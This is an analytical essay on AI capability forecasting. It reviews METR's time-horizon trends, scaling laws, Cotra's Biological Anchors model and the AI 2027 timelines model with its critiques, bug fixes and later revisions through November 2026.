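METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to the rest of the title, these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. This is evidence against a levelling off in mid-2026, though a few months is a short time to see a curve flatten.

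The same tests showed how much the result depends on the kind of task. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a system intensively on work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, but this is harder when success is slow to appear or difficult to define. An exponential trend in one kind of work may not carry over to the other.

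The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's trend has not carried over to real tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares it with OpenAI's data on AI use inside the company. He finds that the length of real tasks completed with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. Both trends could be accurate, but a forecast about the automation of research would then need to extend Naam's, which covers only a few months.

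There is also evidence of acceleration. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimated speed-up on an index of many benchmarks was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

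In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule out this reading. They make it less likely, but they don't establish superexponential growth, because progress could also have sped up once and then continued on a faster exponential.

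METR's explanation matters more than the number. If AI is speeding up the research that improves AI, that could make each doubling shorter than the last. Forecasters need this kind of knowledge from outside the curve, but outsiders can't examine much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

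### Scaling laws and advance predictions

AI developers have one sort of trend with a record of successful advance predictions. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Researchers found that loss falls smoothly as developers use more computation in training:

$$L(C) = aC^{-b} + c$$

$C$ is the amount of computation, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are free parameters. The parameter $c$ is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation the developer used. This kind of formula is called a scaling law.

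OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the most famous test. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI's researchers fitted this formula to much smaller models and forecast GPT-4's final loss very accurately. OpenAI published the forecast only after the result was known, so outsiders have to trust its account of the timing.

The researchers also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models trained with no more than a thousandth of its computation, and were again close. But they reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise when a good bet lost or a bad one won. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they grew larger, but GPT-4 did very well, so anyone who extended the earlier trend would have wrongly forecast a further decline.

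Later research suggests this was not a rare exception. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data on how performance at particular tasks changes with scale, and found that it followed a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on a different collection of text, could alter the trend completely.

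*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) explains part of why multiple-choice test scores are hard to forecast. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40 per cent and no wrong answer more than 35, so it chooses correctly. A larger model might give the right answer 45 per cent but one wrong answer 50. It would then choose wrongly, even though its loss on the right answer is lower. To forecast the score, a researcher has to forecast how the probability of each wrong answer will change, as well as that of the right answer.

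Long tasks add another difficulty, because an improvement that hardly shows in the average quality of the output can multiply the time horizon by ten. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the system must get every one right, and its chance of success at each step is $q$. It has an even chance of finishing the task when $q^n = 0.5$, which gives about 7 steps if $q$ is 90 per cent, 69 if it is 99 per cent, and 693 if it is 99.9 per cent. The relationship is different if the system can notice and correct its mistakes.

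The core assumptions of a capability forecast based on a scaling law are therefore that loss will keep falling along the curve and that a given loss brings a given ability. Developers have tested the first assumption many times, but an accurate forecast of loss does not test the second. Two people can agree exactly about the loss of next year's model while one expects a time horizon of a week and the other expects a year, so if the loss matches their prediction, the Bayes factor between their forecasts is 1.

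## The Biological Anchors forecast and how it fared

A forecaster who knows how much computation next year's models will use still has to decide how much is enough for AI to transform the world. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate this by comparing AI with the human brain and with evolution. Her 169-page draft, usually called Biological Anchors, gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. When she released the draft for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

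### How the forecast works

Cotra considered one route to transformative AI, which was to train a single very large model with the methods of 2020. She asked how much computation that would take and when someone could afford it. The unit is the FLOP, a single step of arithmetic, and GPT-3 had taken about $10^{23}$ of them to train. We can write the forecast as an inequality:

$$S(t) \times H(t) \times A(t) \geq R$$

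$S$ is the number of dollars a developer will spend on one training run in year $t$, and $H$ is the number of FLOP each dollar buys. $A$ is the gain from better algorithms since 2020, so if $A$ is 8, developers need an eighth as much computation for the same result. $R$ is the computation that would produce transformative AI with 2020's algorithms. The left-hand side is effective compute, which is training computation ($S \times H$) multiplied by $A$. The forecast date is the first year in which effective compute reaches $R$.

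Cotra estimated $R$ in six ways. The median for each comes from a guide to the model by Epoch AI, a research organisation.

| Comparison | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | $10^{32}$ | 15–20% |
| Genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | $10^{37}$ | 15–20% |
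| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

Published summaries disagree about whether the short or the long horizon had the larger weight. Cotra assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that all six figures were much too low.

*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay by Scott Alexander, explains the arithmetic behind Cotra's forecast. The brain has about $10^{15}$ synapses, each firing about once a second, which suggests $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Cotra allowed an AI system ten times as much, because designed systems are often less efficient than evolved ones. She then used scaling laws to estimate how much training a network of that size would need.

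The forecast depends on the effective horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This takes a second on a slot machine but may take ten years when starting a company. (METR's time horizon is a different quantity.) Nobody knew which horizon was right, so Cotra used three ranges that together run from one second to about 30 years.

The other comparisons are stranger. A brain performing $10^{15}$ FLOP per second uses $10^{24}$ FLOP over the $10^9$ seconds of childhood and youth, hardly more than GPT-3's training used. Cotra thought such figures far too low and chose a median of $10^{28}$. For evolution, she multiplied the $10^{20}$ animals alive at any moment by $10^5$ FLOP per second each and by the $10^{16}$ seconds since the first neurons. This treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because larger animals barely affect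 the total. The genome comparison gives the model as many adjustable numbers as human DNA has bytes and assumes a long horizon.

If we add up the weights starting from the smallest requirement, we reach 50 per cent within the medium-horizon estimate. The next table applies Cotra's other inputs to that estimate. Spending on one training run starts at \$1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, and the table uses 2.5 years.

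| Year | Spending on one run | Computation it buys (FLOP) | Computation needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | \$1 billion | $4 \times 10^{26}$ | $8 \times 10^{33}$ |
| 2030 | \$6 billion | $9 \times 10^{27}$ | $2 \times 10^{33}$ |
| 2040 | \$180 billion | $5 \times 10^{30}$ | $1 \times 10^{32}$ |
| 2045 | \$440 billion | $5 \times 10^{31}$ | $3 \times 10^{31}$ |

On these figures, someone can afford the training run by 2045. Cotra did the calculation for the whole range of requirements and found a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives her earlier conclusions as a median of about 2050 and roughly a 15 per cent chance by 2036.

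### What moves the date

The time left depends on the size of the gap and how fast effective compute grows:

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log_{10}(R / \text{effective compute now})}{\text{orders of magnitude gained per year}}$$

Suppose the requirement is ten billion times today's effective compute, a gap of ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The gap closes in 20 years if effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times, and in 10 years if it grows tenfold a year.

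An error in the compute requirement has to be enormous to matter as much. At the slower rate, a requirement a thousand times smaller brings the forecast date forward by only six years, and one 100,000 times smaller brings it forward by ten.

In his 2022 essay, Alexander changed several inputs at once to see how robust the forecast was. He gave more weight to the lifetime and evolution comparisons and none to the long horizon, cut the spending limit to 0.1 per cent of GDP, slowed economic growth and the fall in hardware prices, and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but some of these changes pulled in opposite directions, so the small shift is limited evidence that the forecast was robust. A sensitivity test can also miss a problem if it tries too narrow a range of values, and Alexander's faster rate of algorithmic progress still only halved the compute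 required every 18 months.

Using other people's inputs changed the result more. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament into Cotra's model. With inputs from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, the model produced a probability of about 35 per cent for transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75 per cent, so most of them evidently did not believe the rest of the model.

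### The parts that time could test

Every quantity on the left of the inequality has a yearly record. Companies' spending and the price of chips can be compared with what Cotra expected, and algorithmic progress can be compared less directly. Researchers measure it by how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older result. Transformative AI has no older result to match, so they have to assume that progress on other tasks carries over.

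The requirement on the right is the core assumption, and no yearly record tests it in the same way. If a huge training run fails to produce transformative AI, that counts against the lowest estimates but not against the higher ones. An accurate forecast of chip prices is not evidence about the requirement, since someone who put it at $10^{28}$ and someone who put it at $10^{41}$ could have made the same forecast.

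An earlier forecast also tied human-level AI to the brain's computing power. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about $10^{13}$ operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would match this by about 2010 and that human-level AI would follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with it.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

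In 2021, Yudkowsky cited Moravec's forecast in arguing against Cotra's. He argued that the arrival of advanced AI depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware they would need at each level of knowledge. He said that the amount of existing hardware is easy to plot, but the amount needed is almost entirely unknown, and biology doesn't supply it because evolution and engineers use computation in such different ways. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

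He also expected a requirement based on 2020's methods to be too high, because researchers would spend three decades looking for methods that needed less computation and would probably find some. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years. He tested that assumption on the past. It implied that someone in 2021 could have matched any AI system of that time with the techniques of 2006 and about 50 times as much computation. He found this absurd, since in 2006 researchers could barely train networks with more than a few layers.

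This backtest seems to me the best part of his case, because it concerns a number that people could check, and it suggested that Cotra's figure was too low. His claim about biology is harder to assess. It gives a good reason to doubt every estimate in the table, but the true requirement, which nobody knows, could still be near the middle of them.

Cotra had already discussed the possibility that developers might take a cheaper route before they could afford the one she described, which would make her dates too late. She also reasoned that regulation or a lack of data could hold developers back, especially in the early years, which would make her dates too early. She assumed that these effects would roughly cancel out and treated the result as a central estimate.

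In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but valued the model as a rough limit on how long transformative AI might take. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called it the most informative forecast he knew of, but considered it less reliable because of its many assumptions.

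Reading the model as an upper limit answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, since the limit would still hold if a different method needed less compute. But if 2050 is roughly the latest likely date, it can't also be the date by which there is an even chance, so the model no longer gives a median to people who were planning around one.

In a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, compared Cotra's framework to a climate model and said that everyone's forecasts should be variations on it. He argued that someone who thinks data matters more than computation can still use it by changing the computing requirement and how fast it falls. But a framework that can express almost any opinion about when AI will arrive gives little reason to prefer one over another. The comparison is also limited because climate modellers could measure how carbon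 dioxide absorbs radiation, whereas nobody has a comparable measurement of the computing requirement.

### Alexander's retrospective

By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examined why a forecast with such good premises now looked about twenty years too late. Alexander thinks that AI improved mainly because developers used more computation, as Cotra expected, and that effective compute remained a sensible measure of progress. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were also fairly close.

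He blames algorithmic progress. Cotra's halving time implies that algorithms become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but a 2025 review of the model's inputs, based on Epoch AI's data, put the actual figure at 3.0. Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. Algorithms account for a factor of about 2.3 in that threefold difference, and the remaining factor of 1.3 comes from smaller errors, such as not accounting for longer training runs.

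Cotra had relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years, because researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark but not on transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Even without her adjustment, a 16-month halving time would have implied an improvement of only 1.7 times a year, so most of the error came from choosing an unrepresentative task. She had told readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

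The model also used single numbers for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn had argued some years earlier that this made the forecast overconfident. If Cotra had given the rate a wide range, the model would have put more probability on early dates, and readers could have seen more clearly how much the forecast depended on this input.

When the 2025 reviewer put the new figures into a later version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030, which Alexander notes matches current opinion. Climate scientists could re-score old projections with the actual forcing and compare them with measured temperatures. Nobody has built transformative AI, so the revised forecast can only be compared with other forecasts, which vary a great deal. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites an aggregate of prediction markets with a median of 2030, and a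 2023 survey of AI academics with a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The input that produced the 2050 forecast was clearly wrong, but it is too early to say that the date itself was wrong.

### Whether the requirement was wrong too

A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong argued that he had excused the most important error, because estimating the requirement was the hard part and Cotra got it badly wrong. Alexander had said that the extreme comparisons cancel out, so using only the most plausible one barely changes the dates. The reply compared this to an economist who allows for both the Second Coming and an alien landing and still forecasts growth of 2.5 per cent. Even if those two possibilities cancel out, we would still need to know how the economist arrived at 2.5 per cent.

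The reply also disputed Alexander's view that no change of method had disrupted the model. Reasoning models use more computation per run. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, part of the recent progress came from a factor missing from Cotra's inequality. One commenter answered that long reasoning soon becomes expensive to run, so it can replace only a little of the growth in training computation.

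Kokotajlo recalls changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet, around the time it came out, to the value he thought right, and getting a median of about 2030. His estimate of the requirement was much lower than hers, and he thought it might fall faster. A sceptic asked why he didn't admit that he had started with an intuition and looked for numbers to match. Kokotajlo replied that using the model had changed his intuition, though he accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe.

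Two people reached 2030 from the same framework, one by replacing the growth rates with measured ones and the other by also lowering the compute requirement. On Alexander's reading, the structure was sound and one bad input made the answer wrong, so forecasters should keep the structure and measure its inputs better. If the LessWrong reply is right, better measurements won't fix the forecast, because the compute requirement has no good basis. The date alone can't settle who is right, since an early arrival could come from fast growth or a small requirement.

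The measured growth rates support Alexander's explanation of the error but don't show that Cotra's compute requirement was right. Faster growth does mean that the requirement's lower values will be tested sooner. If effective compute started at GPT-3's $10^{23}$ in 2020 and keeps growing 10.7 times a year, it passed the lifetime figure around 2025 and will pass the short-horizon figure around 2029, the medium one in the early 2030s and the evolution one by about 2038. At Cotra's original rate of growth, these tests would have taken nearly twice as long. AI has not yet changed the world as the Industrial Revolution did, which counts against the lifetime figure, though Cotra gave that figure only 5 per cent of the weight.

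### Adding the automation of research

Two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE, kept Cotra's way of setting the compute requirement and added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, both divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate the first 20 per cent. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, and so does the growth of effective compute.

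Davidson's model originally gave a date in the early 2040s. With newer data on computation and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, while GATE gives 2034 with its median inputs. An error in the requirement matters more in these models than in Cotra's. If the requirement is too high, the target is too distant, and AI systems also start automating research too late, which makes growth too slow. The AI Futures model still uses effective compute but sets the requirement by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons, so its core assumption is about that trend rather than the brain.

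## The AI 2027 timelines model and its successor

The AI Futures model replaced a better-known forecast that also started from METR's trend. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming in early 2027. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost everything, follows within the year. Almost a million people visited the website in its first few weeks.

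The story was accompanied by a timelines model, which forecast when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story this happens in March 2027. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and that of Eli Lifland, one of the model's main forecasters, was 2030.

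### The inputs

The model's write-up contained almost no equations. The clearest account of how it works is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, who read the code. The simpler of the model's two versions starts from the length of task at which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time and counts the doublings needed to reach the length required of a superhuman coder.

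| Input | Central value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Current horizon at 80% success | 15 minutes | Measured |
| Time to the next doubling | 4.5 months | Extrapolated |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (Lifland) or 1.5 months (Nikola Jurkovic) | Judged |
| Chance that growth is superexponential | 45% | Judged |
| Time saved on each superexponential doubling | 10% | Judged |
| Speed-up of research from AI in 2025 | 1.1 times | Judged |
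| Speed-up when superhuman coders arrive | 8.5 times (Lifland) | Judged |

Only the first row is a measurement, and the model used it as an exact value although METR had published error bars for it. The doubling time lies between METR's figures of 3.5 months for 2024–25 and seven months since 2019. New results did not immediately show which was right. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80 per cent horizon of 26 minutes. That implies a doubling time of about seven months if we count from February, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system behind the 15-minute starting figure, but four months if we count from April, when the model's simulations began.

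Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about the required horizon by a factor of 80. Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, the horizon has to double ten times to reach Jurkovic's figure and just over 16 times to reach Lifland's. Those doublings take 45 and 73 months on an exponential curve, a difference of more than two years, but 29 and 37 months on the superexponential curve, a difference of about eight months.

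The model then shortens all these times, on the assumption that AI will speed up its own development. It measures progress in months of work at the 2024 pace. When AI makes algorithmic research 8.5 times as fast, the supply of computing power still grows at its old rate, so the model averages 8.5 and 1 to get 4.75 months of progress per calendar month.

The forecasters ran the calculation many times, each time drawing most inputs from ranges around their central values. With Lifland's inputs, the median was August 2027. The second version, which the forecasters preferred, gave December 2028. It starts from the date when AI is expected to match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. It then extends the horizon and adds guesses about how long it will take to overcome several further obstacles.

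### A curve that reaches infinity

With these inputs, the superexponential curve reaches infinity after 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, around the start of 2029, regardless of today's horizon length or the length a superhuman coder needs. titotal reports that a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published late in 2025, argues that how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If the horizon were 7.5 minutes, the next doubling would take five months and the horizon would reach infinity in 50 months.

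This deals with the nanoseconds, but the date still depends almost entirely on the doubling time and the 10 per cent, which nobody had measured. At 5 per cent the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15 per cent after 30. The April model fixed the figure at 10 per cent, though Lifland soon added some uncertainty in an update.

### Running the model backwards

A model of steadily growing speed-ups should also produce sensible estimates for the past. When titotal ran this one backwards, it gave a speed-up of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools made research slower than having no tools. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster.

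The AI Futures Project traced this to a bug. Let $x$ be the fraction of the way from 2025's AI to a superhuman coder. The code calculated the speed-up as

$$1.1^{\,1-x} \times 8.5^{\,x}$$

when Lifland had meant it to be

$$1 + 0.1^{\,1-x} \times 7.5^{\,x}$$

The first formula gives 3.06 halfway to a superhuman coder, and the second gives 1.87. For earlier dates, where $x$ is negative, the first falls below 1 and the second never does. Correcting the bug made the median date nine months later. All the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 per cent. The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, \$500 each.

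titotal was plainly right about this, and the correction repairs it. The repaired formula roughly matches past speed-ups as six people connected with the project estimated them, but those are guesses too. The figure of 8.5 has had no test at all.

The bug also affected how well the model fitted METR's old results. titotal found that the superexponential curve missed them badly and the exponential curve fitted them only loosely. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits much better, which the model's developers say is largely luck because they had not run the model backwards before publishing it. The exponential curve now fits the earliest results worse, which they expected because they had chosen a doubling time faster than the historical one.

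The model deserves some credit for an unplanned fit, but only relative to rivals that fit the data less well. However, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit, if one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of the data. The table shows when each curve reaches the two required horizons.

| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, saving 20% on each doubling | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
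| AI 2027 model with Jurkovic's inputs (before the correction) | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of them, and the authors liked this part of the critique so much that they said it would have been at home on their own blog. Mid-2026 has since passed without a superhuman coder. That counts against the two fastest curves, or at least against combining them with a requirement of 1.5 months. The other four remain.

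### The write-up and the code

For the second version of the model, the write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, assuming a ceiling of 2.0, well above the 1.5 it took as the best human performance. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out close to the scores AI already had, which would mean that AI never reached the human level. The code did not use the curve. It used dates that Lifland and Jurkovic had each entered, and Jurkovic's most likely date was earlier than the curve's whole 80 per cent range.

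The AI Futures Project replied that the write-up listed those dates and that the curve had informed them. titotal withdrew the charge of falsehood but still thought the presentation was misleading. The project agreed that the presentation was unclear and that the RE-Bench stage served little purpose, and it left that stage out of its next model.

The AI 2027 forecasters also conceded that they had widely shared a graph comparing the time horizons of new AI systems with a steep curve that did not come from their model. The caption said that each doubling was 15 per cent easier, although the model used 10 per cent, and the forecasters later found that another bug had given the curve the wrong shape. Kokotajlo and Alexander had both cited new results near this curve as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". The forecasters note that a typical run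 of the model rose more slowly in 2025, so the same results would have looked even better beside it. Even so, outsiders can't credit a forecaster with an advance prediction unless they know which curve the forecaster is committed to.

### Why growth might be superexponential

The authors accepted that they had not argued well for superexponential growth. They dropped the argument that companies now release models sooner after training them, because titotal showed that this implied slower growth. They also agreed that the recent speed-up in METR's trend was weak evidence, since it could be a single switch to a faster exponential. They still concluded that 45 per cent had been too low, for two reasons.

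One argument for faster-than-exponential growth follows from the definition of a time horizon, which measures task length by the time people need. If AI eventually becomes better than people at tasks of every length, no task will be too long for it and its horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve stays finite at any finite amount of effective compute. So if developers can build such a system with a finite amount, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

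The other concerns the skills that long tasks need. To finish a year-long project, people repeatedly plan, divide the work into parts, notice their mistakes and change the plan. A system that can do this for a year may need little extra skill to do it for two. Moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends more on separate pieces of specialised knowledge, which a system has to acquire one at a time.

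titotal doubts that this holds for language models, which learn from examples. The internet has many tutorials for a day's programming and few for a year's. Both arguments are plausible, and neither comes with a measurement. Lifland did try to put numbers on his intuitions without looking at what they implied for the curve. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7 per cent less effort than the last. Comparing weeks with years implied 30 per cent. He regards this as weak evidence, and the next model uses a central value of 8 per cent throughout.

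The argument from infinite horizons gives a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it does not show that the bend has started. The authors accept that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite. They also think it possible, though less likely, that the horizon will become extremely long but never infinite. titotal's objection therefore still applies to the curve in the April model, which bends from the first doubling, but it does not refute superexponential growth in general.

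### Five years later, mostly without new data

AI Futures Project published the replacement, *AI Futures Model*, in December 2025. It forecasts an automated coder, an AI system so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The model then tracks "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. When AI matches the best human in this too, the company has a superhuman AI researcher. In the model, the horizon grows more slowly if companies can't keep adding chips and staff.

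With Lifland's central inputs and superexponential growth, the old model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one gave December 2031. The authors divide the five-year delay roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Revised inputs, mostly about the growth of the horizon | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
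| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research, progress stayed twice as fast forever, but in practice each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. The bug in the speed-up formula explains another part of the two years.

The authors attribute only 0.6 of the five years to slower growth than they expected in AI's 80 per cent horizon. They say better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. A reader in April 2025 could not have learned this from the model's range of dates, because the range covered uncertainty about the inputs but not about what the model had left out. Lifland was right to allow for unknown mistakes by putting his own median later than the model's.

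The new model was also sensitive to the choice of curve. When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth and kept his other inputs, his date for an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the exponential curve gave 2030. He worried that METR would have given up measuring horizons by 2027, so that nobody could tell whether horizons were growing steadily or heading towards infinity. METR's tasks ran out in 2026.

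### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 free parameters. One of them, the amount by which each doubling gets easier, could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Thomas Kwa, who wrote this research note in February 2026, thought the time horizon too poorly defined to settle that number. He built a model with eight parameters that does not use the horizon at all. Its main quantity is $f$, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do:

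$$f = \frac{1}{1 + (E/CS)^{v}}$$

$C$ is computing power and $S$ is the efficiency of algorithms, so $CS$ is effective compute. $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly further growth in effective compute automates the rest. When AI does a fraction $f$ of the tasks, people do only the remaining ones, which multiplies their effective labour by $1/(1-f)$. The multiplier is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99 per cent. The extra research raises $S$, which raises $f$ again.

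Kwa assumed that AI could already do 25 to 50 per cent of the tasks in January 2026. To get from 50 to 73 per cent, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67. He took computing power to be growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 5-fold, which together make effective compute grow 13-fold a year. At that rate the step takes 7 to 20 months. His median date for 99 per cent automation is in 2032, although he left out superexponential growth and kept automation below 100 per cent.

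The date in this model depends mainly on two guesses, $v$ and how quickly improvements to algorithms become harder to find. Kwa's other inputs have modest effects. The result also shows that an early date does not require the horizon to go to infinity.

But both models assume that computing power will keep growing roughly as forecast, that automation increases smoothly with effective compute, and that automating research tasks speeds up research as a whole. Kwa also started from the AI Futures Model and calls his parameter values educated guesses, so the models' agreement does little to support the assumptions they share. He also could not test his model on earlier years, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

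Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. For many readers, the main uncertainty is whether progress will stall.

### The forecasts of 2026

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, because of METR's revised tasks and new results.

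Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. We can work out roughly what this judgement was worth. A horizon of three years is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58, doublings longer than one of a year, and at four months each

$$1.58 \times 4 \approx 6.3 \text{ months}$$

This is about a third of the 18 months by which his forecast moved. The effect would be smaller in a simulation where doublings have become shorter by then. No measurement showed that one year was enough. One of the new results on METR's trend also came from Opus 4.6, so the model's success may have influenced the forecast twice, by raising the trend and by lowering the target.

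By August the AI Futures Project was writing of the "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The authors therefore added two other ways to set the date, one using company revenue and the other using uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simple version of the second method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo judged that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. The time left is then

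$$5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which leads to about May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. It is a weak one. The same few people chose the inputs to every method, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards dates they already believed.

The August update also made clear that the forecasts assume companies will go as fast as they technically can. This is sensible to forecast, but it makes a missed date harder to interpret, because someone would have to estimate how much delay any deliberate slowdown had caused before counting the miss against the model.

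The largest change came on 10 November 2026, after METR's investigation of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR's estimates are right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone substantially slows development. Kokotajlo, whose dates had been the earliest, had previously given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

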